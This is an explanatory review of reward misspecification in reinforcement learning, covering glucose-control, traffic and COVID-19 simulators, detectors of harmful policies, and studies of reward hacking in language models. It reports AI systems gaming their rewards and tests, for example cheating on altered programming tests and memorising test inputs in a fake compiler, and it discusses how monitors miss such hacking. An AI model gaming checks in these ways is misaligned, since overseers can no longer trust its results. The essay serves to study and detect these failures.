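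The agent also receives no information about meals. Their number, size and timing vary randomly from day to day, so the agent has to recognise a meal from its effect on glucose. Its sensor is noisy and only reads from 40 to 400.

Most commercial systems use a simpler method, PID control. A PID controller sets the dose by adding up how far glucose is above a target, how far it has been from the target over time, and how fast it is changing. It reacts only after glucose has changed, so it tends to deliver insulin late after meals. In Fox and colleagues' tests, it took more than 90 minutes to deliver most of its after-meal insulin, while the learned controller took less than an hour.

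### The simulated patients

The simulator is an open-source version of the UVA/Padova model. According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020), this was the first computer model that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments. Its differential equations describe how the gut absorbs food and how glucose and insulin move through the body. Different parameter settings represent ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults.

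Fox and colleagues added the random meals and trained a separate controller for each patient. Each controller chooses a dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The patients need between 16 and 60 units of insulin a day, so Fox and colleagues scaled the maximum dose to each patient. They also mapped half of the network's output range to a dose of zero. When they removed this mapping for one child, the share of test runs that ended in catastrophic failure (glucose below 5) rose from 0 to 6.6%.

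A dangerous policy can come from unstable training rather than a bad reward. Learning was so unstable that when Fox and colleagues tested the final network, almost half of the ten-day runs ended in catastrophic failure. They cut the rate to 0.07% with the same reward by saving networks throughout training, discarding any that let glucose fall below 30 in a trial run, and keeping the one with the lowest risk. To show that a reward caused a failure, researchers need to compare the agent with one trained the same way on a different reward.

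### A score for glucose risk

The risk index in Fox and colleagues' reward is a function that Magni and colleagues published in 2007. For a glucose level b,

risk(b) = 10 × [ 3.5506 × ( (ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932 ) ]²

where ln is the natural logarithm. At b = 70, the logarithm is 4.248, and raising it to the power 0.8353 gives 3.348. Subtracting 3.7932 leaves −0.445, and multiplying by 3.5506 gives −1.581. The square of that, times 10, is 25.

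| Glucose | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| 50 (low) | 56.3 |
| 70 (bottom of the healthy range) | 25.0 |
| 120 (normal) | 1.1 |
| 180 (top of the healthy range) | 3.5 |
| 280 (high) | 25.0 |
| 400 (very high) | 56.3 |

The risk is zero at a glucose level of about 139 mg/dL. A fall of 69 from that level adds as much risk as a rise of 141, so the function treats low glucose as the greater danger.

The formula printed by Fox and colleagues has an error in the first constant and a misplaced bracket, and it does not give the risk of 25 that they state for readings of 70 and 280. The version above, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues printed in 2026, gives 25 for both. Pan and colleagues credit their risk measure to an earlier paper by Kovatchev and colleagues, but their benchmark's code most likely uses Magni's function, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their own rewards come from that benchmark,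 and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* labels the health reward "magni_bg".

Even a reward that covers only health has to weigh one harm against another. Fox and colleagues also tried rewarding time in the healthy range and closeness to a target. They chose the risk function because it led to less hypoglycaemia, although it allows somewhat more hyperglycaemia. Among controllers that were told about meals, the learned one kept the median patient out of hypoglycaemia entirely but left glucose above 180 for 22.4% of the time. The corresponding PID controller left glucose below 70 for 3.2% of the time and above 180 for 18.7%. The learned controller's risk score was about half the PID controller's (4.2 against 8.3), but a doctor who worried more about the long-term complications of high glucose might see less difference between the two.

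### When better control costs more

Pan and colleagues judged their agents by the patient's expected costs. They argued that a patient with little money may prefer the cheapest treatment to the one with the least risk, and cited articles on people who ration insulin because of its price. They priced an emergency visit after a hypoglycaemic episode at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At these prices, the larger network's treatment cost more overall than the smaller network's, although it carried less risk.

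One emergency visit costs as much as 1,350 / 0.32 ≈ 4,219 units of insulin. A better controller that used ten more units a day would cost an extra $3.20 a day, so it would pay for itself only if it prevented at least one visit every 422 days. No controller could do that for a patient who needs emergency care less often than that.

To apply these prices at every step, the reward has to turn occasional visits into a charge for each low reading. The cost formula that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues printed for the benchmark is

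cost reward = −0.32 × (units of insulin) − 0.128 if glucose is below 70

The 0.128 comes from 10 × 1,350 / 105,120, where 105,120 is the number of five-minute readings in a year. This amounts to assuming that a patient whose glucose was below 70 all year would make ten emergency visits. A day below 70 adds $37, and one low reading costs as much as 0.4 units of insulin.

Fox and colleagues' results suggest how much money a controller could save by preventing low glucose. In their simulation of idealised self-dosing, patients spent 4,610 of 90,000 days below 70 mg/dL, which under the cost formula is about one emergency visit every two years, or $1.89 a day. The best learned controller cut those days to 6. If it had needed more than about six extra units of insulin a day to do so, the cost reward would have ranked it below self-dosing, even though it nearly eliminated hypoglycaemia.

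A treatment with more insulin can carry less risk by Pan and colleagues' measure, even though insulin causes hypoglycaemia. They describe the measure as the likelihood of an acute hypoglycaemic episode, but it uses Magni's function, which also rises when glucose is high. A larger network could lower the score by giving more insulin after meals to prevent high readings. If that happened, the cost reward did not count the benefit, because its formula includes no cost for high glucose unless the patient dies. The complications of years of high glucose are expensive as well as harmful, so this true reward omits a large part of the cost it is supposed to measure.

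The result also depends on the price of insulin. At 3 cents a unit, the $1.89 a day would buy 63 extra units, more than any of the simulated patients normally needs. With the same doses, the larger network's treatment could then be the cheaper one.

### The same rewards with their roles exchanged

In the reversed experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the agent trains on cost. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues summarise its policy as one that sacrifices the patient's health for low costs. The printed formulas show why. The health reward subtracts the risk and also 10 points per unit of insulin. Here is how the two rewards score three possible five-minute steps:

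| Glucose | Insulin given | Health reward | Cost reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | None | −56.3 | −$0.128 |
| 120 | 0.1 units | −2.1 | −$0.032 |
| 400 | None | −56.3 | $0 |

A patient with very high glucose and no insulin scores best of the three under the cost reward. The formula includes a penalty of ten trillion points if the patient dies, which in the simulator means that glucose leaves the range from 10 to 1,000. An agent that minimises cost therefore has to keep the patient alive and should avoid readings below 70, but it has no reason to spend money on lowering glucose from 600 to 120.

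The insulin term in the health reward slightly complicates the comparison, because both rewards then favour using less insulin, but the term has little influence. Each unit of insulin lowers the health reward once by 10 points, as much as a single five-minute glucose reading of 216 does, and its effect on glucose lasts for many readings.

Laidlaw and colleagues scored three policies by the health reward. Their reference policy, which imitates a PID controller, earned −72,600, and an agent trained directly on the health reward earned −43,400. The agent trained on cost earned a median of −599,000 over five training runs. That is about −18 on the rescaled measure, less severe than the result in traffic but much worse than the one in the COVID-19 setting. The five runs differed little, with a standard deviation of 1,600, so the low score does not come from the sort of instability that Fox and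 colleagues struggled with.

These totals allow an estimate of how high the patient's glucose was. If the runs had 5,760 steps, as in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, the agent trained on cost incurred an average penalty of 104 per step. A patient would have that risk at a constant glucose of about 590, which would require emergency treatment in a real patient. A constant glucose of 35 would carry the same risk, but the agent would have to pay for insulin to reach it and then pay the charge for low readings. With the same number of steps, the agent trained on health averaged 7.5, close to the median risk of 6.5 that Fox and colleagues report for their controller without meal announcements.

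The agent can reach such levels through small reductions in insulin that add up. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that tends to give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, yet its typical glucose levels are far outside the healthy range. As an invented example, suppose each of 288 daily doses is reduced enough to leave glucose 1 higher than it would otherwise have been. If the body had no other way to dispose of the excess, glucose would rise from 140 to 428 in a day. A person who checked the doses one at a time might see nothing wrong, so keeping each dose close to a familiar one gives limited protection.

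Laidlaw and colleagues found that the two rewards were positively correlated under the reference policy, so even cost could seem a reasonable stand-in for health. Much of this correlation probably arises because a PID controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, so expensive moments also tend to be risky. A designer who looked only at records of ordinary treatment could correctly conclude that cheaper moments are healthier, but wrongly infer that making treatment cheaper would make the patient healthier. Cutting spending on insulin would leave the patient's glucose high.

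### Which reward is the true one?

Pan and colleagues' paper states the goal of the glucose setting inconsistently. Its summary table lists the objective as minimising health risk and describes the proxy as "risk in place of cost". If the objective were to minimise health risk, replacing cost with risk would correct the reward rather than misspecify it. They clearly state in the text that the true reward is expected cost, and their conclusion that the larger network did worse only makes sense if it is.

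The later papers show that the same two rewards can produce a failure whichever one is called true, because whether optimising one lowers the other depends on the simulator and the two formulas, not on the labels. Harm to the patient has to be judged separately, and the two experiments differ sharply on it.

In the reversed experiment, it is fairly easy to judge which agent is better. At $0.32 a unit, even the patient who needs the most insulin spends $19.20 a day on it, so the agent trained on cost can save at most that much on insulin. It is better only for someone who would rather have $19.20 than avoid a day with glucose near 590. In the 2022 experiment the patient is healthier but poorer, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worse unless they know the size of both changes.

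Pan and colleagues have a point that an agent should not ignore the patient's finances. A treatment that a person cannot afford may be useless to them, however well it works in a simulator that supplies insulin for free. But minimising total cost does not describe well what such a person wants. Somebody who can spend $10 a day on insulin, which buys about 31 units, wants the best glucose control that amount can provide. An agent that minimises cost would not spend the $10 unless doing so saved at least as much in emergency care or kept the patient alive. A better objective would minimise health risk subject to a daily budget, or add health risk and cost using a weight that the patient chooses.

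Describing the rewards in words makes the difference easy to see. For their 2026 experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a language model describe each reward as a careful person might. The description of the cost reward states that high blood sugar is acceptable when treating it would cost more than it saves, and ends with the advice to "Spend the least amount of money possible while keeping the patient alive." Few patients or doctors would accept this, although the reward looks harmless when written as a formula with two prices.

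Simple goals were again easier for a language model to turn into a reward. Rewards that Gemini 3 wrote from these descriptions ranked simulated runs with an average correlation of 0.79 with the correct ranking for cost, but only 0.27 for health, where results varied widely between attempts. A description in ordinary language can make clear that very high and very low glucose are both bad, but it does not specify how bad a reading of 280 is compared with one of 60.

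Choosing a reward for glucose regulation is a medical decision, and machine learning researchers may not be in a position to make it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* keeps health as the true reward and cost as the proxy, but excludes glucose regulation from its experiments with rewards that combine several features. The simulator offers several measures of a patient's health, and the paper notes that it is difficult to choose a combination without knowing what a clinician intends.

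## Do more capable agents exploit a bad reward more, and can it be noticed in time?

Pan and colleagues trained agents of different capability on each of nine faulty rewards. With five of these, larger neural networks earned less true reward than smaller ones, and with four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size. If that pattern is general, a designer who tests a small agent and finds nothing wrong learns little about how a larger one will behave. Pan and colleagues therefore also looked for ways to detect harmful policies without seeing the true reward.

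### Nine proxies and four measures of capability

The main measure of capability was the number of parameters in the agent's network. The largest network had about 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

Besides traffic, COVID-19 and glucose, the experiments also included Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river and destroys enemies. The agent sees the raw pixels and chooses among 18 combinations of moving and shooting. The true reward favours scoring points while moving smoothly.

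| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did larger networks earn less true reward? | Was the drop sudden? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Weighs health too little | No | |
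| COVID-19 | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | No | |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | |

One of the four misweightings did harm, compared with three of the four ontological misspecifications. This is weak evidence that the kind of mistake matters, because a split at least this uneven would turn up about half the time even if it didn't.

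Pan and colleagues call the sudden drops *phase transitions*, the physics term for changes such as water freezing. They describe how behaviour changed in two of the four drops. In one, the larger networks blocked the ramp instead of merging, and in the other they locked the town down early. In the glucose setting, the true reward also fell as networks grew, but without a sudden drop.

They tried three other measures of capability, each in one environment. In Riverraid they varied training time, using the proxy that penalises jerky movement too little. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but with further training the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. This proxy had looked harmless when they varied the size of the network.

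The traffic experiments varied how precisely the agent could control its cars by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size. A smaller step made the agent more capable. With the network's size fixed and speed as the proxy reward, finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy roughly unchanged. The extra testing in the epidemic simulator, which gives the agent better information, had a similar effect.

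These last two results are weaker evidence of exploitation than they first appear. An agent that got better at exploiting its proxy reward should score higher on it, and these agents did not. They seem to have found different policies that scored about the same on the proxy but lower on the true reward. That is still bad for the designer, but it doesn't show that the extra capability went into optimising the proxy.

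### How firm are the thresholds?

Few training runs support each threshold, and three of the four thresholds come from the same traffic simulator. Pan and colleagues' detection benchmark, which gives an idea of the number of runs, contains 13 policies trained without political cost in the reward, spread over a range of network sizes. With so few runs, chance matters a good deal, and more runs could easily move a threshold or show a gradual change instead.

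Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of capability. A larger network can represent more complicated policies, but whether it learns them depends on the training algorithm, its settings and the length of training. Fox and colleagues, for example, made their insulin controllers far more reliable just by choosing more carefully which saved network to keep. Plotting each agent's true reward against its proxy reward would be a more direct check, since the proxy reward measures how well the agent achieved the objective it was trained on.

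A sudden drop can also come from the way the true reward is computed. The political cost in the COVID-19 setting is a good example, because it grows with the square of the shortfall in infections. Suppose a series of ever larger networks raises restrictions by four stages, each network acting slightly earlier than the last, and the number of infected people stays constant while it does so. By the formula that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues printed, the political cost is:

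| People infected when the network acts | Political cost of four steps |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 1 | 25.6 |

Each network in this invented series starts restrictions at one infection fewer than the previous network, which may be only a day or so sooner. True reward would appear to drop suddenly on a graph with a handful of points, while a graph of the day restrictions began would show them starting gradually earlier.

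The parked car is a more convincing case of a real transition, because a car either merges or does not. In the invented example with 24 cars, stopping 4 of them raises the average speed only if the other 20 can exceed 24 metres per second. If small networks can keep an empty highway moving at 23 and larger ones at 25, small networks score higher by merging and larger ones by parking. A slight improvement in skill then barely changes the proxy, but the 4 parked cars never arrive. A designer watching only the proxy would see no warning before the change and little sign of it afterwards.

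Nobody seems to have repeated the sweep over network sizes on these simulators. Laidlaw and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the simulators to compare remedies. Their results confirm that the faulty rewards can do severe damage, but not that the damage starts at a particular network size. The newer evidence on capability comes from language models, which differ from these agents in important ways.

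### What happened with language models

The closest parallels are experiments that train models of several sizes on the same faulty reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests, which a program could pass by trickery. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of those tests but less than 10% of a complete set. By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of the programs written by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion.

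The experiment is good evidence that larger models hacked this reward more, but it provides no evidence that they began to do so abruptly, although Beigi and colleagues call the pattern "threshold-like". The hacking rate rose by about 18 percentage points per doubling in model size between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and by 17 points in the single doubling from 7 to 14 billion. The three points therefore lie almost on a straight line on the logarithmic scale normally used for model size.

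Two similar experiments found different effects of model size. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with a weak language model checking their answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that a stronger panel of graders rejected grew at a comparable rate at all three sizes. The panel also scored the larger models higher, so they gained in real quality while exploiting the weak grader about as much as the smaller ones did. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, but the lowest rate in the study, for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with an improved reward and clean data, was still 11.9%.

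*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) compares finished models from different companies. It alters programming tests to contradict the written instructions, which the models are told to follow, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the strongest tested, cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set and 76% in another. But newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Cheating rates also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, so they don't measure capability alone. On a set of simpler tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%.

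*EvilGenie* (2025) found that more capable Anthropic reasoning models hacked less, but it found no significant trend over time across all the models it tested. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) also found less hacking in more capable models. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

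Their gap, however, mixes cheating with poor programming. Some agents exploited the visible tests, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. But a weak programmer who honestly tries to build a database may also produce features that work separately and fail together. A gap that shrinks as models improve could therefore reflect better programming, with no change in willingness to cheat. In Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment, by contrast, the larger networks did worse by the true reward than the smaller ones, which is harder to explain by a lack of skill.

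Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that most of the five models it tested hacked more often as the tasks became harder. Any given set of tasks is easier for a stronger model, so it may hack less on that set but just as much on tasks that are hard for it. *EvilGenie* could not rule out this explanation for its own downward trend.

Whether capability raises or lowers the rate of hacking probably also depends on whether the best exploit scores higher than the best honest policy. In an ordinary benchmark, a correct program passes all the tests, so a good enough programmer has nothing to gain by cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work cannot pass, and the more capable models generally cheated more. The traffic simulator is similar to *ImpossibleBench*. With speed as the proxy, no way of merging scores as well as blocking the ramp, so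 a better optimiser ends up blocking it. Beigi and colleagues' models fit this pattern less neatly, because an honest solution could get full marks. But those models never passed more than about half of the complete tests, so cheating may well have been the easier way to a high score.

A model can fail to learn an exploit that earns little more than normal play. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes seven failed attempts to train a language model with half a billion parameters to exploit a faulty score in the word game Wordle. In the early attempts, an exploit was worth only 0.03 or 0.04 points more than normal play, and training on the faulty score mostly made the model better at the game. Raising the advantage to about 1.2 points made the exploit appear during training, but it disappeared by the end. Each attempt was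 a single run, so the later failures are hard to interpret.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, does not infer a general effect of scale from rates like these, because models of different sizes usually also differ in their training, their prompts and the tasks researchers set them. It treats a comparison within one model family as more suggestive. On a tool-use benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The two models are the same size, so this comparison is closer to Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment with longer training than to their experiments with larger networks.

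Overall, the evidence supports Pan and colleagues' claim that more capable agents often exploit a bad reward more, but not that they always do. The evidence for sudden thresholds has hardly grown since 2022.

### Polynomaly: finding harmful policies without the true reward

Pan and colleagues named their detection task Polynomaly. A detector receives a reference policy, which they call the trusted policy, and a set of unknown policies. It must identify the harmful ones among the unknown policies without access to the true reward.

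To build the task, they trained policies of various sizes on proxy rewards for traffic and COVID-19 and estimated each policy's true reward from 5 to 32 runs. One author labeled the policies, and they dropped any that author found ambiguous. The reference policy is a small or medium-sized network, since those had mostly behaved well.

Their detectors measure how differently the unknown policy and the reference policy choose their actions. Suppose that in some state the reference policy gives the possible actions the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the unknown policy gives them q₁, q₂ and so on. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each set of probabilities with their average, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2:

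JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The *Hellinger distance* compares square roots:

H = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance are both 0 when the policies agree completely and 1 when they never choose the same action. For example, suppose the reference policy raises restrictions with probability 0.1, keeps them with probability 0.8 and lowers them with probability 0.1, while the unknown policy has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.23 and the distance is 0.41.

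A detector has to combine the distances from a run's hundreds of steps into one score. Pan and colleagues used either the mean over the run or the range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest. The choice matters a lot when a policy does its damage on a few days. In a 200-day epidemic, for example, one policy might be at a distance of 0.41 from the reference on four days and 0.02 on the rest, while another is at 0.10 every day. The second policy looks more suspicious by the mean (0.10 against 0.03), but the first looks more suspicious by the range (0.39 against 0).

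They evaluated each detector by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector gets 100% and random guessing gets 50%.

| Policies trained on | Harmful | Acceptable | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
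| Merge, misweighted reward | 7 | 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured near the merge | 9 | 7 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 7 | 16 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted reward | 9 | 3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, no political cost | 6 | 7 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60% on at least one set of policies, so none worked everywhere. The range did best on COVID-19, possibly because the political cost arises only on the few days when the government tightens the rules. The mean Jensen-Shannon divergence did slightly worse than chance there, so the harmful policies were, if anything, closer on average to the reference policy than the acceptable ones were.

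The sets are so small that most of these differences may be luck. Six harmful and seven acceptable COVID-19 policies make 42 pairs, and each pair a detector misorders lowers its score by 2.4 points. A detector that ordered the 13 policies at random would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. By the same calculation for each set, only one of the 15 scores in the table, the 88.1%, is more than two standard deviations above 50%, and one such score among 15 is not very surprising.

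Pan and colleagues also report an *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged policies that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful policies that the detector flags). They use the threshold that gives the highest F1, which requires the labels. Even so, some of these scores mean little. On the merge with misweighted rewards, all three detectors reach 0.824, the same score as flagging all ten policies without looking at them. Flagging them all gives a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, so the F1 is 2 × 0.7 × 1 / 1.7 = 0.824.

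A single label could also change the best result in the table. On COVID-19, the range of the Hellinger distance has a highest F1 of 0.923, which requires a threshold that flags all six problematic policies with one false alarm. All five of the detector's misordered pairs must therefore involve that one acceptable policy. If the author who assigned the labels had called it problematic, the AUROC would have been 100% instead of 88.1%.

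Another weakness of the design is that the reference policy is a fairly small network, while the harmful policies tend to come from large ones. A detector might score fairly well in these environments by picking up differences that are related to size but not to harm. To rule this out, the benchmark would need plenty of large networks that behave well, such as ones trained on the true reward.

### Have later detectors done better?

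Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ran the closest later test on the same simulators in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, the first version of their paper on correlated proxies. They compared two ways of measuring a policy's distance from a reference policy. One uses action distributions, as Polynomaly's detectors do. The other uses the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state or state-action pair. A simulated highway has too many states to list, so they trained an additional network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and used its scores to estimate the distance.

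They divided every training run into ten segments and counted a segment as reward hacking if the agent had a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the reference policy. The AUROC for recognising those segments was:

| Setting | Occupancy measure | Action distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Glucose | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| COVID-19 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The glucose result makes sense because each of that agent's doses looks normal on its own, while the patient's glucose ends up at levels the reference policy seldom reaches.

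The scores in this table are higher than those on Polynomaly, but the difference probably comes mostly from the test, so the table isn't good evidence of a large advance. In traffic, even the distance between action distributions scores 0.98, whereas Pan and colleagues' versions of that idea scored between 53% and 71% on policies trained with the same substitution of speed for commute time. Laidlaw and colleagues included runs in which a penalty held the agent close to the reference policy. Many of their harmless segments were therefore close to it by design, which makes them easy to classify by distance. Ten segments from one run also resemble each other, so the test contains fewer independent cases than segments. The comparison between the two columns is more trustworthy, because both distances were tested on the same segments.

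*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) improved on the labelling by having three experts label 2,156 episodes from 15 environments. The experts agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement). An ensemble of six detectors had 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall, so about one alarm in five was false and it missed nearly one hacked episode in five. The paper gives two values for the ensemble's AUROC, 0.808 in a table and 0.863 in a figure caption.

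Two of the six detectors use the true reward, which Polynomaly does not allow. One compares the ratio of proxy to true reward with its normal value, and the other checks for a fall in the correlation between the two rewards. These two detectors also contribute the most. Removing either lowers the F1 score from 0.80 to about 0.76, while removing any of the other four lowers it by at most 0.013. None of the 15 environments simulates traffic, an epidemic or glucose, so the study provides little evidence about how well anyone could detect harmful policies in those settings.

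Shihab and colleagues found that hacking developed gradually in 67% of cases, began suddenly in 24% and came and went in the remaining 9%. These figures describe changes during training, not differences between network sizes, but they suggest that hacking can begin suddenly, though it usually doesn't.

Good policies also differ from the reference, which is a harder problem for any detector based on distance. Designers train a new policy hoping to improve on the old one, and an alarm at every departure would block the improvements too. The Wordle post tested this directly. It could not get hacking to emerge by itself, so it trained models to imitate a scripted cheat, then checked whether records of an older policy's games could distinguish the cheats from harmless changes. One standard statistic measures how much of the old record remains usable for judging the new policy. It fell to 0.00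 for every cheat evaluated this way, but it also fell to 0.03 for the best honest improvement. When the post compared policies equally far from the old one, none of six diagnostics passed its test for being specific to hacking.

One of the policies that exploited the reward also solved more games than the policy it started from (64.5% against 53.0%), so someone who tracked only the share of games solved would have approved it. But its score on the true measure, which gives more credit for quick solutions, fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

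### Warnings before the damage

An overseer can read what a language model writes or ask it questions. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, language models that read the transcripts caught 86 to 89% of cheating on simple programming tasks but only 42 to 65% on more realistic tasks that involved many files. This kind of oversight also catches cheating only after it has happened.

Beigi and colleagues looked for an earlier signal. At regular points in training, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests and failed the complete ones. They asked the model whether each program was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers, and the warning score was the share of programs for which all three answers were good. The score passed 0.35 around step 124, and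 sustained hacking began around step 164.

The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate showed. Models that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high warning score averaged a 37% hacking rate 20 steps later, compared with only 25% for models that already hacked 15 to 30% of the time but had a low score. But the score stayed high after the researchers switched to a correct reward and hacking almost stopped. It measures whether a model understands how to cheat, which a model can do without cheating. The 40-step lead also depends on a threshold that Beigi and colleagues chose after seeing the results, although they report that the order of events is the same for nearby values.

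None of this is easy to apply to an insulin pump or a traffic controller, because their networks output doses and accelerations and cannot be questioned. Building the set of cheating programs also required the complete tests, which amount to the true reward.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested the self-gap, a signal for when to stop training. For the two smaller models, it peaked at exactly the step where the graders' consensus score was highest, and for the largest model it peaked 75 steps earlier. Stopping at the self-gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the consensus score, while using the training reward to decide when to stop lost 0.45 to 1.81%. The weak grader did so little damage in these runs that even stopping by the training reward lost little.

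In the three simulators, a perfect stopping rule would help much less than one might expect. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on the proxy reward, then used the true reward to pick the best point in each training run, which no real designer could do.

| Setting | Reference policy | Best moment in training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2,280 | −2,240 | −57,380 |
| Glucose | −72,640 | −78,260 | −599,020 |
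| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −9.18 | −29.57 |

Stopping training at the right time avoids nearly all of the damage in traffic and glucose, but the resulting traffic policy is hardly better than the imitation of human driving, and the insulin policy is worse than the imitation of an ordinary controller. In these two settings, even a designer who knew exactly when to stop would do about as well by keeping the reference policy instead of training on the proxy. The agent learns something clearly useful before it starts to do harm only in the COVID-19 setting.

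## When does leaving a cost out of the reward do harm?

Four of the nine faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues tested did no harm as the networks grew, so a faulty reward does not always cause harm. Whether an omitted cost matters depends mainly on whether the agent can increase its proxy reward by letting that cost rise, and on how high the cost can go.

### Goals that compete for the same resources

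*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values. For a recommender system, these might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the person's true utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the agent has used up the available resources, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The agent maximises a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

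Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state under this optimisation, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so the agent could not have finished optimising.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the person is certain to lose. First, any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is impossible or very bad. (Formally, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. Completely optimising any incomplete proxy then pushes true utility to u or below, and u can be as low as one likes if the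 minimum is low enough. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns: the more of an attribute there is, the less good another unit of resources does.

As an invented example, suppose a road authority values the flow of traffic on a highway, x, and on its ramp, y. Zero stands for an ordinary day, and x + y cannot exceed 0, so a unit of improvement on one road makes the other a unit worse. The true utility is

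U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

which means that each unit of decline on a road doubles the annoyance there. The proxy counts only x, and at the start the ramp has priority.

| Highway flow x (the proxy) | Ramp flow y | True utility U |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 4 | −4 | −16.06 |
| 6 | −6 | −64.02 |

The true utility improves until the two roads are equal, then falls without limit. At the start, shifting a small amount of resources from the ramp to the highway does 16 times as much good as harm, so ignoring the ramp helps for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the proxy covers the attributes on which resources currently do the most good, and the agent wastes nothing, small increases in the proxy also raise true utility. The COVID-19 agent that first improved on the reference policy and later fell far below it followed the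 same pattern.

Changing either condition makes the omission harmless. If a traffic light always lets some cars through, so that y cannot fall below −1, the agent stops at x = 1 with a utility of −2.5, which is higher than its starting utility. With constant returns, such as U = 2x + y, each unit moved to the highway adds 2 to utility and subtracts 1, so the authority should want the agent to ignore the ramp.

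In the traffic and glucose simulators, the neglected goal can get much worse. A car can wait on a ramp until the run ends. When blood glucose is just below the fatal level of 1,000, the health risk is about 191 per step. The reference policy's average penalty is about 13 per step, assuming runs of 5,760 steps.

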